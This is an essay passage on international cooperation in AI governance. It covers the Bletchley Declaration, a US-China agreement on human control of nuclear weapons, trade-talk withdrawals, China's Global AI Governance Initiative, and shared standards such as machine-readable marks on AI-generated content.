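Countries with very different AI laws have already agreed on some risks. In November 2023, China, the United States and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas where the most capable models could do serious harm. A year later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement required the countries to adopt similar laws, and neither provided for inspections, so each side has to trust the other.

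Trade agreements are more demanding because they limit what a country may do at home. In autumn 2023 the United States withdrew proposals from digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization and in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group of mostly Asian and Pacific economies. According to 川島, it did so because it wanted to keep room for domestic rules on AI and related matters. That is a good reason for a government that hasn't decided how to regulate a technology.

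On the Chinese side, Zhi wants to turn the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China launched in October 2023, into practical measures, and supports international cooperation as far as national security allows. That condition could rule out much of the cooperation, because the most useful information to share, such as a model's results in tests for cyberattacks, is also what governments most want to keep secret.

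Technical standards are easier to share. China and the EU both require AI-generated content to carry a mark that software can read. If they agreed on a format for the mark, a platform in Paris could recognise that a video made with a Chinese app is AI-generated, even though the two laws differ on who must add the mark and who must check it. Countries could also share a method for testing whether a model helps people build weapons, even if one country used the result to block a release and another only required the company to publish it. No common standard would help with the Chinese requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values", because other countries don't share that aim.
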